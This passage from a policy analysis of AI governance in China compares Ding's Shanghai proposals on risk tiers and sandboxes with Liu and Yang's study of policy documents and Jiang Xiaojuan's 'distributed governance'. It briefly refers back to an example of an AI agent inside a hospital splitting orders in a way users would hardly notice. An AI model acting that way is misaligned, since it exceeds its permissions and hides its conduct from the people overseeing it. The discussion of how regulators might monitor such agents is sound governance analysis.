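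The sandbox proposal needs similar detail. Some important AI rules are national, including the 2023 measures on generative AI, so Shanghai would presumably need central approval to relax them. Companies would also need to know how long a trial could last, what would end it and who would pay for any harm. Ding's 2022 insurance plan could help cover harm, but he does not return to it.

These details determine how demanding the policy would be, though a newspaper article has little room for them and officials could work them out later. A city could announce risk tiers and sandboxes, inspect very little, and still fit Ding's description.

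Ding's international proposals are even more general. He wants Shanghai's experience to inform international rules through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in the city and which 29 countries joined as founding members during the 2026 World AI Conference. Zhao more specifically proposes that countries recognise one another's safety tests and share information about risks. Countries would first need to agree on what the tests should measure, and Zhao acknowledges that their standards differ widely.

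### Two outside views of Chinese AI governance

A study of Chinese policy gives some support to Ding's interest in how people use AI. In *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*, written in 2025, Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang (2026) coded 42 policy documents from January 2017 to April 2024 by topic, the groups the rules concern and type of policy.

Of Liu and Yang's 64 topic codes, 35 concerned data protection, 15 algorithms, 12 general governance and only 2 computing power. They call this pattern heavy at the front, meaning data, and light in the middle and at the back. This does not mean that Chinese regulators check AI only before its release. Liu and Yang note that guidelines from 2021 already combine algorithm registration with inspections, risk monitoring and safety assessments, so Ding's proposed move from products to behaviour would extend existing practice.

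The finding on users is more relevant to his argument. Only 10 of 115 codes concerned users, compared with 37 for managers and regulators and 34 each for developers and suppliers. Users include organisations in fields such as medicine and finance, so the hospital in the example above would count as one. If policies contain little about users, a hospital could buy a properly registered agent and still receive little guidance on which permissions to give it.

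Liu and Yang searched for documents using seven keywords, including "data", "network" and "information", which may have increased the share of data protection rules in the sample. Their counts measure how often policies cover a subject, not how strict the rules are or whether anyone enforces them. The sample ends in April 2024, so it doesn't cover how regulators have since responded to AI agents.

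Liu and Yang give people outside government a larger role than Ding's 2026 article does. They propose user committees that could object to automated decisions, and operating standards for high-risk uses. They would also require developers and suppliers to train users and warn them of risks. This is closer to what Ding wanted in 2022. Like him, they support regulatory sandboxes, which they would combine with industry self-regulation in fast-moving fields such as generative AI.

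Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has deeper doubts about relying on the state. Jiang (2025) argues in *分布式AI治理* that companies and other organisations understand their own circumstances better than regulators do, and that technology changes faster than law. The EU's AI law took more than three years to go from draft to entry into force, and ChatGPT appeared in the meantime. Jiang therefore recommends "distributed governance", in which groups of companies, technical experts and users agree on their own rules and use technology to check that members follow them.

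One of her examples is the Chinese technology company Tencent. In early 2025, it introduced terms for its AI assistant Yuanbao that gave the company permanent rights over what users uploaded and what the AI produced. Users objected, and Tencent changed the terms three times between 1 and 5 March without any public intervention by the government. Jiang argues that because companies need users, concern for their reputation can make them respond faster than a regulator could.

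But Tencent's users could read the terms they disliked. They would find it much harder to notice an agent that splits orders inside a hospital. Jiang recognises this problem and wants the state to require companies to be open about their algorithms. She would also keep central rules and severe punishments for serious harms, and stricter precautions in high-risk areas such as finance and the military. Distributed governance would still depend on the state for information, and for enforcement when reputation is not enough.

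Jiang's argument is a problem for Ding's plan if city officials would have to monitor thousands of agents themselves, but less of a problem if companies do the daily monitoring and officials check whether they do it well. Industry groups are already developing suitable tests. Jiang describes a safety standard for running AI agents that Ant Group, Tsinghua University and China Telecom wrote with more than 20 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The standard turns general principles into specific checks, such as a security audit of an agent's memory. Shanghai could require similar tests for its higher risk tiers, though it would still need inspectors who could tell when a company had tested its agent badly.
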